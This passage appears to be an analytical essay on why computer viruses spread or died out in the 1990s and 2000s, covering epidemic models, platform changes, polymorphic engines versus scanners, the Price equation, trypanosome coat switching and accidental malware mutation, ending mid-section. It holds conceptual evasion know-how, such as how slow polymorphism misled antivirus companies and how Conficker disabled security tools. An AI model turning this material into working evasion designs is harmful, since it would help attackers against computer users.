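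Their claim about older products was a little generous. Virus Bulletin's *The 1995 Scanner Top Ten* (1995) tested 24 products on 11 boot viruses common in the wild. Seven products found seven or fewer of the viruses, and Microsoft's found only two. Some of these failures had nothing to do with signatures, since several products would not read one of the diskettes. But scanners were not equally good at finding every common virus, so detection could still have favoured some over others.

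### A simple model of an epidemic

The IBM group borrowed a model from the study of infectious disease to work out how much removal should matter. In its simplest form, every computer is equally likely to infect every other. Let b be the rate at which an infected computer infects others when all of them are clean, and d the rate at which users find and clean up infections. If i is the infected share of all computers, it changes at the rate

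b i (1 − i) − d i

The factor (1 − i) is there because contact with a computer that already has the virus adds no new infection. If b is less than d, the virus dies out. If b is greater than d, the infected share settles where new infections and removals balance, which is at

i = 1 − d/b

Suppose b is 0.5 per month and d is 0.4. At first, 100 infected computers produce 50 new infections a month while users clean up 40, so the virus spreads. Once 20 percent of computers have it, a fifth of the contacts reach machines that are already infected. Every 100 infected computers then produce only 40 new infections a month, and the number of infections stops growing. If a better scanner raises d to 0.5, each infection produces on average at most one new infection before it is removed, and fewer when some contacts reach infected machines, so the virus dies out.

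White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, notes that 1 − d/b is also the chance that a virus starting on a single computer becomes established. With the original rates, four out of five such introductions fail by chance, because users clean up the first few infections before they spread.

In this model, detection can decide which viruses last. If two viruses spread equally fast, the one that scanners find slightly sooner can die out while the other persists. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, suggested that many viruses were below the threshold, which would partly explain why so few known viruses appeared in real incidents. But a virus can be below the threshold for reasons other than detection, such as a bug that stops it from copying itself reliably.

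A temporary increase in removal should have no lasting effect, because the infected share returns to the same level once b and d are back to normal. Events in March 1992 came close to testing this. News reports had warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on March 6, and people worldwide bought antivirus software and checked their computers. IBM's incident reports reached unprecedented levels in the two weeks before March 6. People found Stoned, the most common virus at the time, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports were unusually low for the next few months and then rose again. White, Kephart and Chess describe the effect as a temporary depletion of viruses of all kinds.

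### Why the simple model fails

The model doesn't easily explain why successful viruses stayed rare. For a virus to level off at 0.1 percent of computers, d/b has to be 0.999, so if b is 0.5, the removal rate d must be 0.4995. If d were 1 percent higher, the virus would die out, and if it were 1 percent lower, the virus would level off at 1.1 percent of computers, eleven times as many.

One virus might happen to have rates that close together, but nearly all of the successful boot, file and macro viruses levelled off at a low share, even though the three types spread in different ways and users noticed them for different reasons. White called this "a coincidence too remarkable to believe" and concluded that something was wrong with the model.

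The most obvious fix is to drop the assumption that every computer is in contact with every other. People in the 1990s mostly exchanged diskettes within small groups. If Alice shares with Bob and Bob shares with Carol, Alice and Carol probably share too, so an infection soon reaches computers that are already infected. Kephart and colleagues found that simulations with this kind of clustering reproduced the slow initial growth. Clustering also lowered the plateau, but not enough to match IBM's records.

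White considered two other fixes. Some groups of computers, such as those on college campuses, might be constantly infected and keep passing viruses to everyone else. He thought this would not be enough by itself, because when contacts are local, such a group infects only its neighbours. The infection goes no further unless the virus can already spread through the wider population. He suggested combining the two ideas, with clusters at every scale and a few especially infectious computers in each.

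He also suggested that viruses never reach their natural plateau because something interrupts them first, perhaps a new operating system or a wave of people updating their antivirus software. This would explain the low numbers without relying on coincidence, although White thought it did not explain why so few viruses had become established in the first place.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, changed the pattern of contacts more drastically. In a scale-free network, most computers have few contacts, but a small number have very many. They built such networks by adding computers one at a time and linking each to three existing ones, favoring those that already had many links. They then simulated infection and removal on networks of up to 8.5 million computers.

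The threshold disappeared. A computer with thousands of contacts is soon reinfected after each cleaning and goes on to infect others, so even a virus that spreads poorly can persist. If r is the infection rate per contact divided by the removal rate, the infected share for small r is approximately

i = 2e^(−1/(3r))

The virus infects 0.1 percent of computers when r is about 0.044. If removal becomes 1 percent faster, that share drops to about 0.093 percent. In the simple model, the same change would make the virus die out. If removal becomes twice as fast, the share drops to about one computer in two million. Better detection on such a network can therefore make a virus extremely rare without eliminating it, at least while the network is very large.

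This removes the need for a coincidence, but Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani did not measure the network that viruses used. They reasoned that email attachments travel along connections like those of the Internet, and extended this to other viruses because all types showed similar statistics. Boot viruses mostly travelled on diskettes, and we can only guess whether diskette exchange had hubs on the same scale.

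### How long strains lasted

In the same paper, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also measured how long strains survived, which is more useful for the question of selection. They used Virus Bulletin's monthly incident reports from February 1996 to March 2000, which covered 814 viruses, and followed the strains that both appeared and disappeared in that period. Many were gone within two months. After that, the number of survivors fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and six to nine months for file viruses.

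An exponential decline means that a strain's risk of disappearing doesn't depend on its age. For boot and macro viruses, the risk was about 7 percent a month, whether the strain was six months or two years old. Antivirus companies usually had a signature available within days or weeks of the first report, so most of a successful strain's life came after scanners could recognise it. The calculation may understate this, because it leaves out strains such as Form that were already circulating in 1996 and any that were still circulating in 2000.

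Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that a virus's survival depended less on when a signature became available than on whether people took precautions. Owning a scanner was evidently not enough. Route Fifty's *Survey* (1998) describes an International Computer Security Association study in which 98 percent of the respondents' PCs reportedly had antivirus software, yet incidents in the first two months of 1998 were 48 percent higher than a year earlier. Some of that increase could be because people with scanners notice more viruses, but the scanners had clearly not kept viruses out.

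### Changes of platform

The IBM group's own explanation was that computers had changed. White, Kephart and Chess supported it with the histories of four viruses, all of which scanners could detect.

Brain, one of the first DOS viruses, infected only diskettes. It spread well while people started their PCs from a diskette and kept working. Once most PCs had hard disks, people rarely did this, and after 1990 IBM saw Brain only once, in 1992.

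Stoned could also infect hard disks, but it spread only to diskettes in the computer's first drive, the A: drive. Because it started out on 5.25-inch diskettes, it could move only between computers whose A: drive took that size. Stoned had been the most common virus in the world, but it gradually declined as manufacturers switched to 3.5-inch drives.

Form had neither limitation. It infected almost any diskette in any drive, and it stayed on the hard disk. It rose steadily through 1992 and 1993 to become the most common virus worldwide. Stoned declined as Form spread, even though both were boot viruses that scanners could readily detect.

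Jerusalem, a file virus, held steady through 1991 and then declined for no obvious reason. IBM recorded five incidents in 1994 and one in the part of 1995 that the paper covers. Changes in diskette type couldn't explain this, since Jerusalem could spread on any kind. The IBM group attributed the decline to Windows 3.1, which led users to remove file viruses. In its laboratory tests, Windows often would not start with a typical file virus in memory, but with many boot viruses it started normally and the virus went on infecting diskettes. Boot viruses rose from about half of all incidents to nearly 90 percent by the second quarter of 1995.

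In 1994 the group predicted that file viruses would keep declining and that still-rare boot viruses would become common. AntiEXE and AntiCMOS, two boot viruses that could spread from within Windows, then became nearly as common as Form. This prediction helps the group's case because it is easy to blame an operating system for a decline after the fact.

Windows 95 ended this period by stopping most boot viruses from spreading and warning users about most changes to the boot sector. Macro viruses took over because people exchanged documents far more often than programs, and a macro virus could run on any kind of computer with Microsoft Word. Three changes therefore favoured some viruses over others without involving scanners. In the model's terms, Windows 3.1 raised the removal rate of file viruses, Windows 95 lowered the infection rate of boot viruses, and document sharing gave macro viruses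 a higher infection rate than file or boot viruses.

Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* tables show the same succession. Concept, the first macro virus found in the wild, accounted for about 3 percent of reports in 1995 and nearly 18 percent in 1996. Its share fell to 4 percent by 1998 and 0.03 percent in 2000.

Platform change explains Concept's decline less well, because macro viruses as a group were still common. A newer one called Cap led the Virus Bulletin table for 1998 with 13 percent. If scanners were catching up with an old strain, we would expect a newer one of the same type to replace it. White mentioned updated antivirus software only as a possible reason for the decline of the earlier macro viruses. The IBM group did not test this explanation with the kind of experiment it had run on Windows.

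### Polymorphic and plain viruses compared

Polymorphic viruses should provide the clearest test, because they were written to defeat signatures. In the mid-1990s they often succeeded. All 24 products in *The 1995 Scanner Top Ten* found more than 91 percent of a standard set of file viruses, but 11 of the 23 that completed the polymorphic test found less than 35 percent of its 4,796 infected files. If detection decided which viruses lasted, polymorphic viruses should have been replacing other kinds.

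Of the 52 incidents that Virus Bulletin (1994) listed for May 1994, Form caused 21, while the polymorphic viruses Pathogen and Tequila caused one each. The annual tables show much the same pattern. The figures below are percentages of all reports in each year, with variants of each virus combined.

| Virus | Kind | 1995 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | plain boot virus | 14.30 | 9.05 | 3.92 |
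| AntiEXE | plain boot virus | 11.41 | 7.60 | 4.33 |
| Concept | plain macro virus | 2.76 | 17.58 | 4.08 |
| Natas | polymorphic, infects files and boot sectors | 1.84 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Tequila | polymorphic, infects files and boot sectors | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| One_Half | polymorphic, infects files and boot sectors | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

Polymorphic viruses look more successful when ranked by how many antivirus professionals reported them. *The WildList* (Wells, 1997) compiled reports from 45 participants around the world of viruses they had confirmed in real incidents. In July 1997, Form and Concept tied for first with 37 participants each, One_Half was third with 36, and Natas tied for ninth with 28. Wells warned that this ranking does not show how common each virus was, because the list is cumulative and a participant who has seen a virus once in the past year and a half counts as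 much as one who sees it every day. One_Half had spread widely, but it caused very few of the incidents.

Scanners also got much better at finding polymorphic viruses in these years, largely because of emulation. In the test for Virus Bulletin's *Faster, Stronger, Swifter* (1997), only two of 21 products found less than 35 percent of the polymorphic samples, and 11 found more than 95 percent. The set of samples had changed since 1995, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that change alone. Norman's product, for example, went from 33 percent to 100 percent.

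The combined share of Natas, Tequila and One_Half fell by about 86 percent between 1995 and 1998, compared with 73 percent for Form. We would expect this faster decline if these viruses were losing an advantage. But they were DOS viruses that infected program files as well as boot sectors, so the spread of Windows would also have reduced their share.

None of these records allows a clean comparison between polymorphic and plain viruses. The most common plain viruses infected boot sectors or documents, whereas polymorphic code was used mainly in viruses that infected program files, which had become poor hosts under Windows 3.1. The three polymorphic viruses in the table also infected boot sectors, which may have helped them more than polymorphism did. Fifteen participants in Wells's ranking reported Tremor, a polymorphic virus that infected only files. Slightly more reported Cascade and Jerusalem,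 which were much older and easier to detect.

Two Windows 95 viruses in the 1998 table, both of which infected program files, are a closer match. CIH, which was not polymorphic, had 3.7 percent of reports, and the polymorphic Marburg had 0.7 percent. But with only one virus of each kind, the difference could easily come from where and when each was released.

The tables may also undercount polymorphic viruses, because infections that scanners miss go unreported. Two places among the ten most widely reported viruses would be impressive if polymorphic viruses made up 2 percent of all known viruses, but unremarkable if they made up 20 percent. The tables and the WildList don't include that percentage.

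A proper test would compare pairs of viruses that were released in the same places at the same time and differed only in whether the decryptor varied. It would also count infections without relying on scanners. Nobody has run such a test. The existing figures show that being hard to detect was not enough to make a virus common, since the viruses that scanners missed most often were never among the most common. But they can't show whether polymorphic viruses became more common than they would have with a fixed decryptor.

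### A well-known worm that lasted for years

Conficker, by contrast, shows that a program can last for years after every antivirus company knows how to find it. It was a worm, malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and appeared in November 2008. It got in through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed, but in January 2009 about a third of all computers still did not have the fix. A second version, released in December 2008, could also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords.

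*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses unusually good data on how long the worm lasted. Infected computers tried to contact a new list of web addresses every day to receive instructions. A group of companies and researchers took control of these addresses and logged every computer that connected. This count did not depend on an antivirus program recognising the worm, which makes it much better than incident reports for studying what scanners fail to remove. The worm's owners lost control of it early on and abandoned it, so after 2009 the numbers mostly reflect cleanup rather than changes to the worm.

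Infections peaked around the end of 2010. In the median country, the number of infected computers then fell by 37 percent a year, halving about every year and a half. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years. Asghari and colleagues tried to fit epidemic models to these figures but gave up. Standard models assume constant rates, which is unlikely over six years, and in some countries quite different parameter values fitted the data equally well.

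Conficker lasted even though tools to remove it were available. Microsoft distributed one through Windows automatic updates, and antivirus products could detect the worm. But Conficker turned off updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to security websites. Many of the computers it infected were also already poorly maintained. Countries with higher rates of unlicensed software tended to have more infections, and Asghari and colleagues point out that people with pirated copies of Windows often switch off updates. National campaigns to notify the owners of infected computers had no measurable effect. Cleanup even seemed to go more slowly than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

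Here the removal rate d depends on whether a scanner can recognise the program and whether a working scanner ever examines the computer. By 2010 scanners could recognise Conficker, but it survived on computers that no working scanner examined. Polymorphic code would have helped it very little on those computers.

Another platform change may have sped up Conficker's decline. According to a news report republished by Vulners, Microsoft linked the decline to better passwords and to its 2011 decision to turn off Autorun, the feature that let programs on a USB drive start by themselves. McRee (2013), in *Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report (SIRv14) released*, reports that Conficker's share of threats on business computers fell by 37 percent between 2011 and late 2012. The logs that Asghari and colleagues used show a smoother decline that began before these changes, and the researchers found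 no single event that set it off. The decline was slow in either case, and in October 2012 Conficker still made up 6.6 percent of the reports in the Virus Bulletin (2012) table.

At least one polymorphic virus was also very common in those years. Key Communications' *Top Ten Threats January 2011* (2011) ranks Sality, which infects program files, fourth among the threats that the antivirus company ESET detected that month. *2012 Trends In Retrospect*, from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, puts Sality first in its list of the top malware of 2012. But Sality also disables security software, as Conficker did, so its success can't be credited to polymorphism alone.

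## Does a self-altering virus produce variation that selection can act on?

Incident records only allow comparisons between strains, so they can't show whether removal changed anything within a strain. A scanner may recognise some copies of a polymorphic virus and miss others, and this variation could contribute to such a change if it were inherited. In most of these viruses, however, a copy that escapes the scanner doesn't pass its appearance on.

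### Simulated mutation

Random changes usually break a program, which is why Nachenberg writes that polymorphic viruses "do not mutate at all" and that their engines only "simulate the process of mutation". Most mutants of a biological virus are not viable either, but there are so many that some succeed. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, only a fraction of a percent of a program in x86 machine code, the language of ordinary PCs, tolerates random changes.

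A more important difference from real mutation is that the next copy doesn't inherit the change. Nachenberg (1996), in *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, explains that the mutation engine sits inside the encrypted part of the virus, next to the body. The virus copies both exactly, but it builds the new decryptor without using the parent's. In the notepad example, this is like copying the hidden lines exactly but making up a new line 6 each time. If the old line 6 mentioned sharpening a pencil, the new one probably won't.

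Skulason's *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* describes a case that illustrates that copies of a polymorphic virus don't inherit their decryptors. An antivirus company obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus that a reviewer was going to use to compare scanners. Its product couldn't detect the virus, so the company seems to have added search strings for those particular files. The product scored 100 percent in the review, but it later turned out to detect only 5 percent of the virus's copies. If copies inherited their decryptors, the strings would also have worked on the samples' descendants.

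### Differences in looks and differences in behaviour

Iliopoulos and colleagues distinguish cryptic variation, where copies of a virus look different but do the same thing, from functional variation, where copies behave differently, for example by using a new security hole or imitating a harmless program. They argue that even the most sophisticated metamorphic viruses are designed to produce only cryptic variation.

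If an antivirus company can recognise a virus by its behaviour, every copy is equally exposed, however different the copies look. Emulation likewise exposes every copy of a polymorphic virus, even if the engine can generate what Nachenberg calls "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors.

Polymorphic engines sometimes produce functional differences by mistake. Skulason mentions that one of the SMEG viruses occasionally generated corrupted copies. These copies could not spread, so they did not pass the differences on.

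Iliopoulos and colleagues go further and argue that without functional variation, copies will never differ in reproductive success. That is true only if the detector ignores appearance. In the tests of Dark Avenger's engine, most scanners missed some infected files and caught others, although all the files contained the same virus. Purely cryptic differences gave those copies different chances of survival, but the copies did not pass the differences on to their offspring.

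### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate survival from inheritance. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains his equation in words and symbols. It divides the change in a population's average, from parents to offspring, into two parts. The selection part measures whether parents with more of a trait leave more offspring. The transmission part measures whether offspring differ systematically from their parents. In symbols,

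change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait value, and w is its relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. Δz is the average trait value of the parent's offspring minus the parent's own. E is the average over all parents, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when parents with high z tend to have high fitness.

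A parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice in the next generation, so the offspring's average is E(w(z + Δz)), or E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), gives the change. Because the average of w is 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z, so the change is that covariance plus E(w Δz).

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, not a prediction, since it follows from the definitions alone. Some critics therefore consider it empty, and compare it to the footballer who says his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is what someone learning the game needs to know. The equation can't establish whether any real virus evolved, but it does show that we need to know both how many copies a scanner misses and what the offspring of those copies look like.

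### Two invented cases

The following cases use invented numbers and leave out the effects of chance. Suppose a scanner recognises 90 percent of the forms that a virus's engine can make. Of 1,000 copies, it removes 900. The other 100 each make ten new copies, so there are again 1,000. Let z be 1 for a copy the scanner doesn't recognise and 0 for one it does. The average of z starts at 0.1.

The 1,000 original copies produced 1,000 new ones, an average of one each, so the survivors have a relative fitness of 10 and the removed copies have 0. Only the surviving tenth, with w = 10 and z = 1, adds to the average of wz, which is therefore 1. Subtracting the starting average of z, 0.1, gives a selection term of +0.9. Selection can't be stronger here, because every parent of the next generation is a copy the scanner missed.

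Now suppose each new copy takes a new form at random. A survivor has z = 1, but only a tenth of its offspring escape recognition, so Δz is −0.9 on average. The transmission term is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.9) = −0.9, which cancels the selection term. The scanner recognises 900 of the new copies, as it did before, and repeated rounds of removal don't make the virus any harder to find.

Suppose instead that each copy has a 1 percent chance of drawing a fresh form and otherwise keeps its parent's. Of the 1,000 new copies, about ten draw a fresh form, and the scanner recognises nine of those. The selection term is still +0.9, but the transmission term is only −0.009. The share that escapes recognition rises from 10 percent to 99.1 percent in one generation. The next scan removes about nine copies instead of 900, so the virus then grows almost tenfold.

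It might seem odd to call selection strong in the case where nothing changes. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes another way of dividing the same change, which the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers. It compares the parents' fitness with their offspring's trait instead of the parents' own trait, and it averages Δz over all parents without weighting by fitness. Applying it to the invented cases requires assuming that a removed copy would have made new copies by the same rule as a survivor.

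| | Fresh form every time | Fresh form 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, standard version | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Transmission, standard version | −0.9 | −0.009 |
| Selection, Okasha's preferred version | 0 | +0.891 |
| Transmission, Okasha's preferred version | 0 | 0 |
| Total change | 0 | +0.891 |

In Okasha's preferred version, selection never acted on the virus that always draws a fresh form, because escaping the scanner makes no difference to what its offspring look like. Its drawback is that it gives parents that leave no offspring as much weight as those that do, and here nine out of ten parents leave none. Either version gives the same total and the same practical conclusion.

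All these figures leave out the missed files themselves, which can pile up on a disk without any inheritance.

### When the scanner changes too

In the cases so far, the scanner never changes, and the virus that keeps its parent's form appears much more likely to survive. Suppose instead that the antivirus company collects the 100 surviving forms and adds a signature for each before the next scan, while its scanner still misses a tenth of the other forms the engine can make.

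A hundred more signatures barely affect the virus that draws a new form for every copy, if its engine has billions of forms. About 100 of its 1,000 copies still escape. Of the other virus's 1,000 copies, about 990 have a form that the company has just added, so they are caught. The other ten have drawn a new form, and only one of them escapes.

A virus that never keeps the same form can't gain from a form that the scanner misses, so selection can't improve its disguise. It also can't lose much when the antivirus company adds a signature for that form. Virus writers had good reason to prefer this design, since they knew that companies would collect samples and update their products.

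### The engine is inherited

The virus changes its decryptor with every copy but copies its engine exactly. Selection can therefore act between strains whose engines differ in quality. Gardner calls the set of things being compared the "arena of selection", which here consists of copies of several strains rather than one.

Another invented case starts with 500 copies of a virus whose engine makes forms that a scanner recognises 90 percent of the time, and 500 copies of a virus with a better engine, whose forms it recognises half the time. After a scan, 50 and 250 copies are left. If each survivor becomes ten copies, there are 500 and 2,500, and the better engine's share has risen from 50 to 83 percent. After another round, it reaches 96 percent. The average chance of escaping rises from 0.3 to about 0.43 in the first round. This rise is due entirely to selection, because every copy has the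 same engine as its parent.

This selection can't go on for long. Gardner notes that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to the trait. Once nearly all copies have the better engine, almost no variance is left. The average chance of escaping can approach 0.5 but can't exceed that until somebody writes a better engine, because this kind of selection only chooses among designs that programmers have already made.

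Nachenberg's 1996 paper gives some idea of how many designs selection could act on. Researchers knew of 50 mutation engines, and Symantec counted 13 of them in the wild in mid-1996, up from 10 a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of polymorphic viruses in the wild rose from 16 to 20. Polymorphic viruses made up about 5 percent of the more than 8,000 known viruses, or roughly 400, so the 20 in the wild were about one in twenty of them. IBM had seen a similar share of all known viruses among its customers. The comparison is rough because the two companies counted differently, but it gives no sign that an engine made a virus much more likely to spread.

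The 13 engines in the wild were not necessarily the best of the 50, since an engine's success also depended on the virus that carried it and on where someone released that virus. Antivirus companies also had more reason to work on a popular engine, because one detector could catch every virus that used it.

### Viruses that change slowly

Some viruses did keep the same decryptor for a while. Skulason describes "slow polymorphic" viruses, whose samples all seem to have the same decryptor if they come from the same machine. Samples from another machine, or from another day, have a different one. He says this is meant to mislead antivirus companies. A researcher who infects some test files on one computer sees the same decryptor in all of them and may conclude that the virus is merely encrypted. The company then releases a single search string, which fails on other people's computers. Memorial,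 the Windows 95 virus with 96 decryptors, may have posed a similar problem, since Ször and Ferrie also call its technique slow.

Slow polymorphism comes closer to the case in which copies usually keep their parent's form, but it isn't necessarily inheritance. If the machine or the date determines the decryptor, a copy resembles its parent because both were made on the same machine or on the same day. Barnyard grass would not have come to look like rice if the soil had determined its looks. If a scanner misses the form that a virus takes on one computer, all the copies made there survive, which helps the virus stay on that computer. But when one of those infected files reaches another computer, the strain loses that advantage, because the new copies take the form determined by that computer, which the scanner may well recognise.

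A virus could instead store its decryptor and pass it on, changing it only occasionally. The variation would then be heritable, and selection could favour forms that scanners miss. To tell the two designs apart, a researcher would have to move an infected file to a new machine and see whether the virus's offspring keep the old decryptor.

The best-documented example is Marburg, one of the first two Windows viruses with a true polymorphic engine. Péter Ször and Mikko Hyppönen wrote in a 1998 description for the antivirus company F-Secure that it changed its decryptor "very slowly", but they didn't say what triggered the changes. The virus spread widely that summer, mainly because publishers distributed it by accident. The British magazine PC Gamer had three infected programs on its July cover CD, one of which started automatically when the reader watched a preview video. In August, the game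 WarGames shipped with an infected registration program.

The publishers evidently failed to notice Marburg, and slow polymorphism is only one possible reason. The virus also deleted the databases that several antivirus products used to check files for changes, and it avoided infecting many antivirus programs so as not to set off their self-checks. The publishers may also have used poor scanners or none. Once a disc was in production, the virus's own copying hardly mattered, because the factory reproduced each infected file exactly, including the decryptor, so one search string per file would have been enough to find the virus on every disc.

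Metamorphic viruses can come closer to real inheritance. A polymorphic engine builds each decryptor from scratch, but a metamorphic virus may rewrite the body it received from its parent. Some changes can then build up, as they did in Evol's constants over the first few generations.

Ször and Ferrie add, however, that metamorphic viruses usually avoid producing forms very close to their parent's. The more thoroughly a virus rewrites itself, the less a copy's evasion of a scanner predicts whether its offspring will evade it too. To measure how far evasion is inherited, we would compare how often scanners miss the offspring of copies they missed with how often they miss the offspring of copies they caught. The percentage of files missed in an ordinary scanner test can't provide this comparison, because it doesn't show which file descended from which.

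### Parasites that change their coats

Tsetse flies spread African trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness in people and nagana in livestock. The parasites also survive by changing how they look, but their changes are heritable. Each cell has a dense coat of one kind of protein, and its genome has hundreds of intact genes for alternative coats. *Competition among variants is predictable and contributes to the antigenic variation dynamics* reports that the cells can divide every six to seven hours in the blood and tissues.

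*Genome hyperevolution and the success of a parasite* (Barry, Hall and Plenderleith, 2012) puts the rate at which the parasites switch coats at about one in 1,000 cells per generation. The first wave of infection in a cow can exceed 100 billion parasites, so more than 100 million will already have switched to a different coat. The cow's antibodies against the common coat kill most of the parasites, but some of the switched ones survive and multiply. Their offspring nearly always inherit the new coat, so selection can act on it. This process, called antigenic variation, repeats in waves and can keep an infection going for years.

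Trypanosome coats are a good example of cryptic variation. Barry and colleagues think the coat protein lost any specific biochemical function early in its evolution, so its sequence was free to vary. A trypanosome with a new coat functions no differently, but its descendants can still replace the others. Selection therefore doesn't require functional variation, as long as the differences in appearance affect survival and are inherited.

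The coat also keeps antibodies away from the molecules underneath, which are the same in every cell. A polymorphic virus can't protect its body from an emulator this way, because it has to decrypt the body to run.

A trypanosome that keeps the same coat for too long risks being caught by the immune system, much as an unchanged virus risks being caught by an updated scanner. *Masters of Disguise*, a review of trypanosome coats, explains that in theory the parasite should switch coats fast enough to escape the immune response but not so fast that it uses up its supply. Real infections contain a greater variety of coats than the minimum sufficient switching rate would produce. Researchers have found as many as 83 coats at once and estimate that there can be up to 100. Only about half of the detectable variants become established, so the extra variety may make up for the many that fail.

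Trypanosomes differ from polymorphic viruses most in that their switching system evolved. Barry and colleagues call this second-order selection, meaning selection of the mechanisms that generate diversity rather than of any particular coat. The genome holds nearly 2,000 coat genes and fragments, and the parasite uses most of them so rarely that selection has little chance to act on them directly, yet they are diverse throughout. Barry and colleagues infer from this pattern, not from direct observation, that lineages with better ways of generating new coats outlasted the others.

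Rates of switching vary between populations. According to *Epigenetic Regulation of Virulence Gene Expression in Parasitic Protozoa*, about one cell in 500 switches per generation in trypanosomes that a fly has recently transmitted, compared with one in 10,000 to one in a million in laboratory cultures. An obvious explanation is that laboratory cultures have no antibodies to escape, so fast switching is no longer useful.

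One experiment gives some reason to doubt that growth in culture slows antigen switching. *Developmental competence and antigen switch frequency can be uncoupled in Trypanosoma brucei* (McWilliam, Ivens and colleagues, 2019) followed three lines grown in culture for 58 to 73 days. The parasites became worse at turning into the form that infects flies, an ability that is useless in a laboratory dish, but their switching rates did not change significantly. Two months may have been too short. The low rates in older laboratory lines also come from different strains and methods, so they may not be comparable. The paper concludes that the two traits can evolve independently, but its results don't show what makes switching slow down.

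The rate at which a trypanosome switches coats can evolve because the parasite sometimes makes errors when it copies its switching machinery. Switches seem to start at an unstable stretch of DNA next to the active coat gene, and a mutation there could in principle make them more or less frequent. A polymorphic virus copies its engine byte for byte, so the range of forms the engine can produce and the rate at which it changes them stay as the programmer set them.

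## Has malicious code ever evolved without an author?

A virus sometimes copies itself incorrectly, and other software sometimes alters it as it spreads between computers. Most of these accidents probably break the virus, but a few have produced working viruses that nobody wrote. Some programmers have also tried to cause such changes deliberately. To count as evolution, a change must arise without a programmer's help, be passed on to later copies, and help them survive.

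### Accidents in the wild

The damaged CIH virus that most scanners missed clearly changed without human help. Since CIH wasn't polymorphic, the copies presumably carried the same damage and escaped the same scanners, which should have been an advantage. But Iliopoulos and colleagues, who report the case, don't say how many computers the damaged form reached or how soon antivirus companies updated their scanners to detect it.

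Macro viruses changed by accident far more often. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe an error in Microsoft Word that randomly corrupted macros, creating thousands of variants. Many still worked because the original viruses included instructions to continue after an error, so Word often ignored the damaged parts. A variant could reproduce as long as the one command that copied the macro was intact.

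The NPAD virus had more than 70 variants, and *Mushy Mutating Macros* attributes virtually all of them to simple corruption. NPAD had about 100 lines of code, roughly half of which rarely ran, so damage there usually did no harm. Viruses that consisted of a single small macro generally did not survive corruption. NPAD's variants show that a virus can tolerate random changes and pass them on, but not that the changes were useful. Most of the damage survived because it made no difference to what the virus did, and it would have helped the virus only where it altered something a scanner checked.

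Some macro viruses lost macros when they copied themselves. Virus Bulletin (1999) gives the example of a virus with three macros, which run when the user opens a document, saves it, or saves it under a new name. The virus copies all three macros when a document opens, but a programming mistake makes it leave one behind when the user saves under a new name. Antivirus researchers called the result a "devolved" virus, and a virus could devolve more than once, losing a different macro each time. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints the article, adds that some devolved viruses could no longer replicate.

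Devolution is one of the few documented cases in which accidental changes accumulated, but the changes were losses. These losses still created work for antivirus companies. In *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, Vesselin Bontchev warns that a product that mistakes one variant for another may damage the user's document when it tries to remove the virus.

Microsoft also created new viruses by accident. Word 97 used a new macro format and came with a converter for old documents, which also converted any viruses in them. Virus Bulletin (1999) describes the results as completely different viruses, some of which didn't work, since the converter's success rate was about 90 percent by Microsoft's estimate. The ones that did work could now run on Word 97, though no programmer had ported them. Microsoft had programmed the converter not to convert the most common viruses, including Concept and the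 original NPAD, so obscure viruses were more likely to be converted. But the test versions of Office 97 lacked this filter, and several viruses got through.

This conversion is probably the most useful accidental change on record, given how much platform changes mattered in the 1990s. But it was hardly a random mutation, because programmers had done the difficult part by designing the converter to keep macros working.

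Two viruses could also end up in the same document, where their macros sometimes merged with each other or with the user's own. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "a form of evolution" and compare it to coinfection in biology, in which two viruses in one cell can produce a hybrid. They thought antivirus programs could still manage such mergers, but predicted that a merged virus might one day escape detection by growing too large for the scanner to examine. They give no example of this happening.

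Hybrids also formed between viruses and worms. A worm is a program file, so a virus that infects program files can infect a worm and travel with it when it copies itself to another computer. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a virus called Pinfi that spread this way. Security products didn't always recognise an infected worm, so the combination could help both programs survive. In January 2012 the antivirus company Bitdefender reported about 40,000 such hybrids among 10 million infected files, or 0.4 percent. This count can't show whether the hybrids did better than worms on their own, because a virus that infects every program it finds will infect worms whether or not it benefits.

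Iliopoulos and colleagues mention that a worm can also escape detection after an antivirus program removes a virus that had infected it. If the removal leaves the worm slightly different from the original, a scanner may no longer recognise it. Removal then creates variants as well as selecting among them.

The evidence that malicious code changed by accident and passed on those changes is much stronger than the evidence that the changes helped it survive. To show that one of them helped, researchers would have had to count the altered and unaltered forms over several months and find that the altered form's share grew for reasons other than luck. Reports of a new variant usually come from a researcher who has received a sample, which is little evidence of how common the variant was.

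### Viruses written to evolve

Some virus writers deliberately imitated evolution instead of relying on accidents. Zellome, a worm that spread by email in 2005, used a genetic algorithm, a problem-solving method that starts with random candidate solutions, keeps and combines the better ones, alters some at random, and repeats this for many generations.

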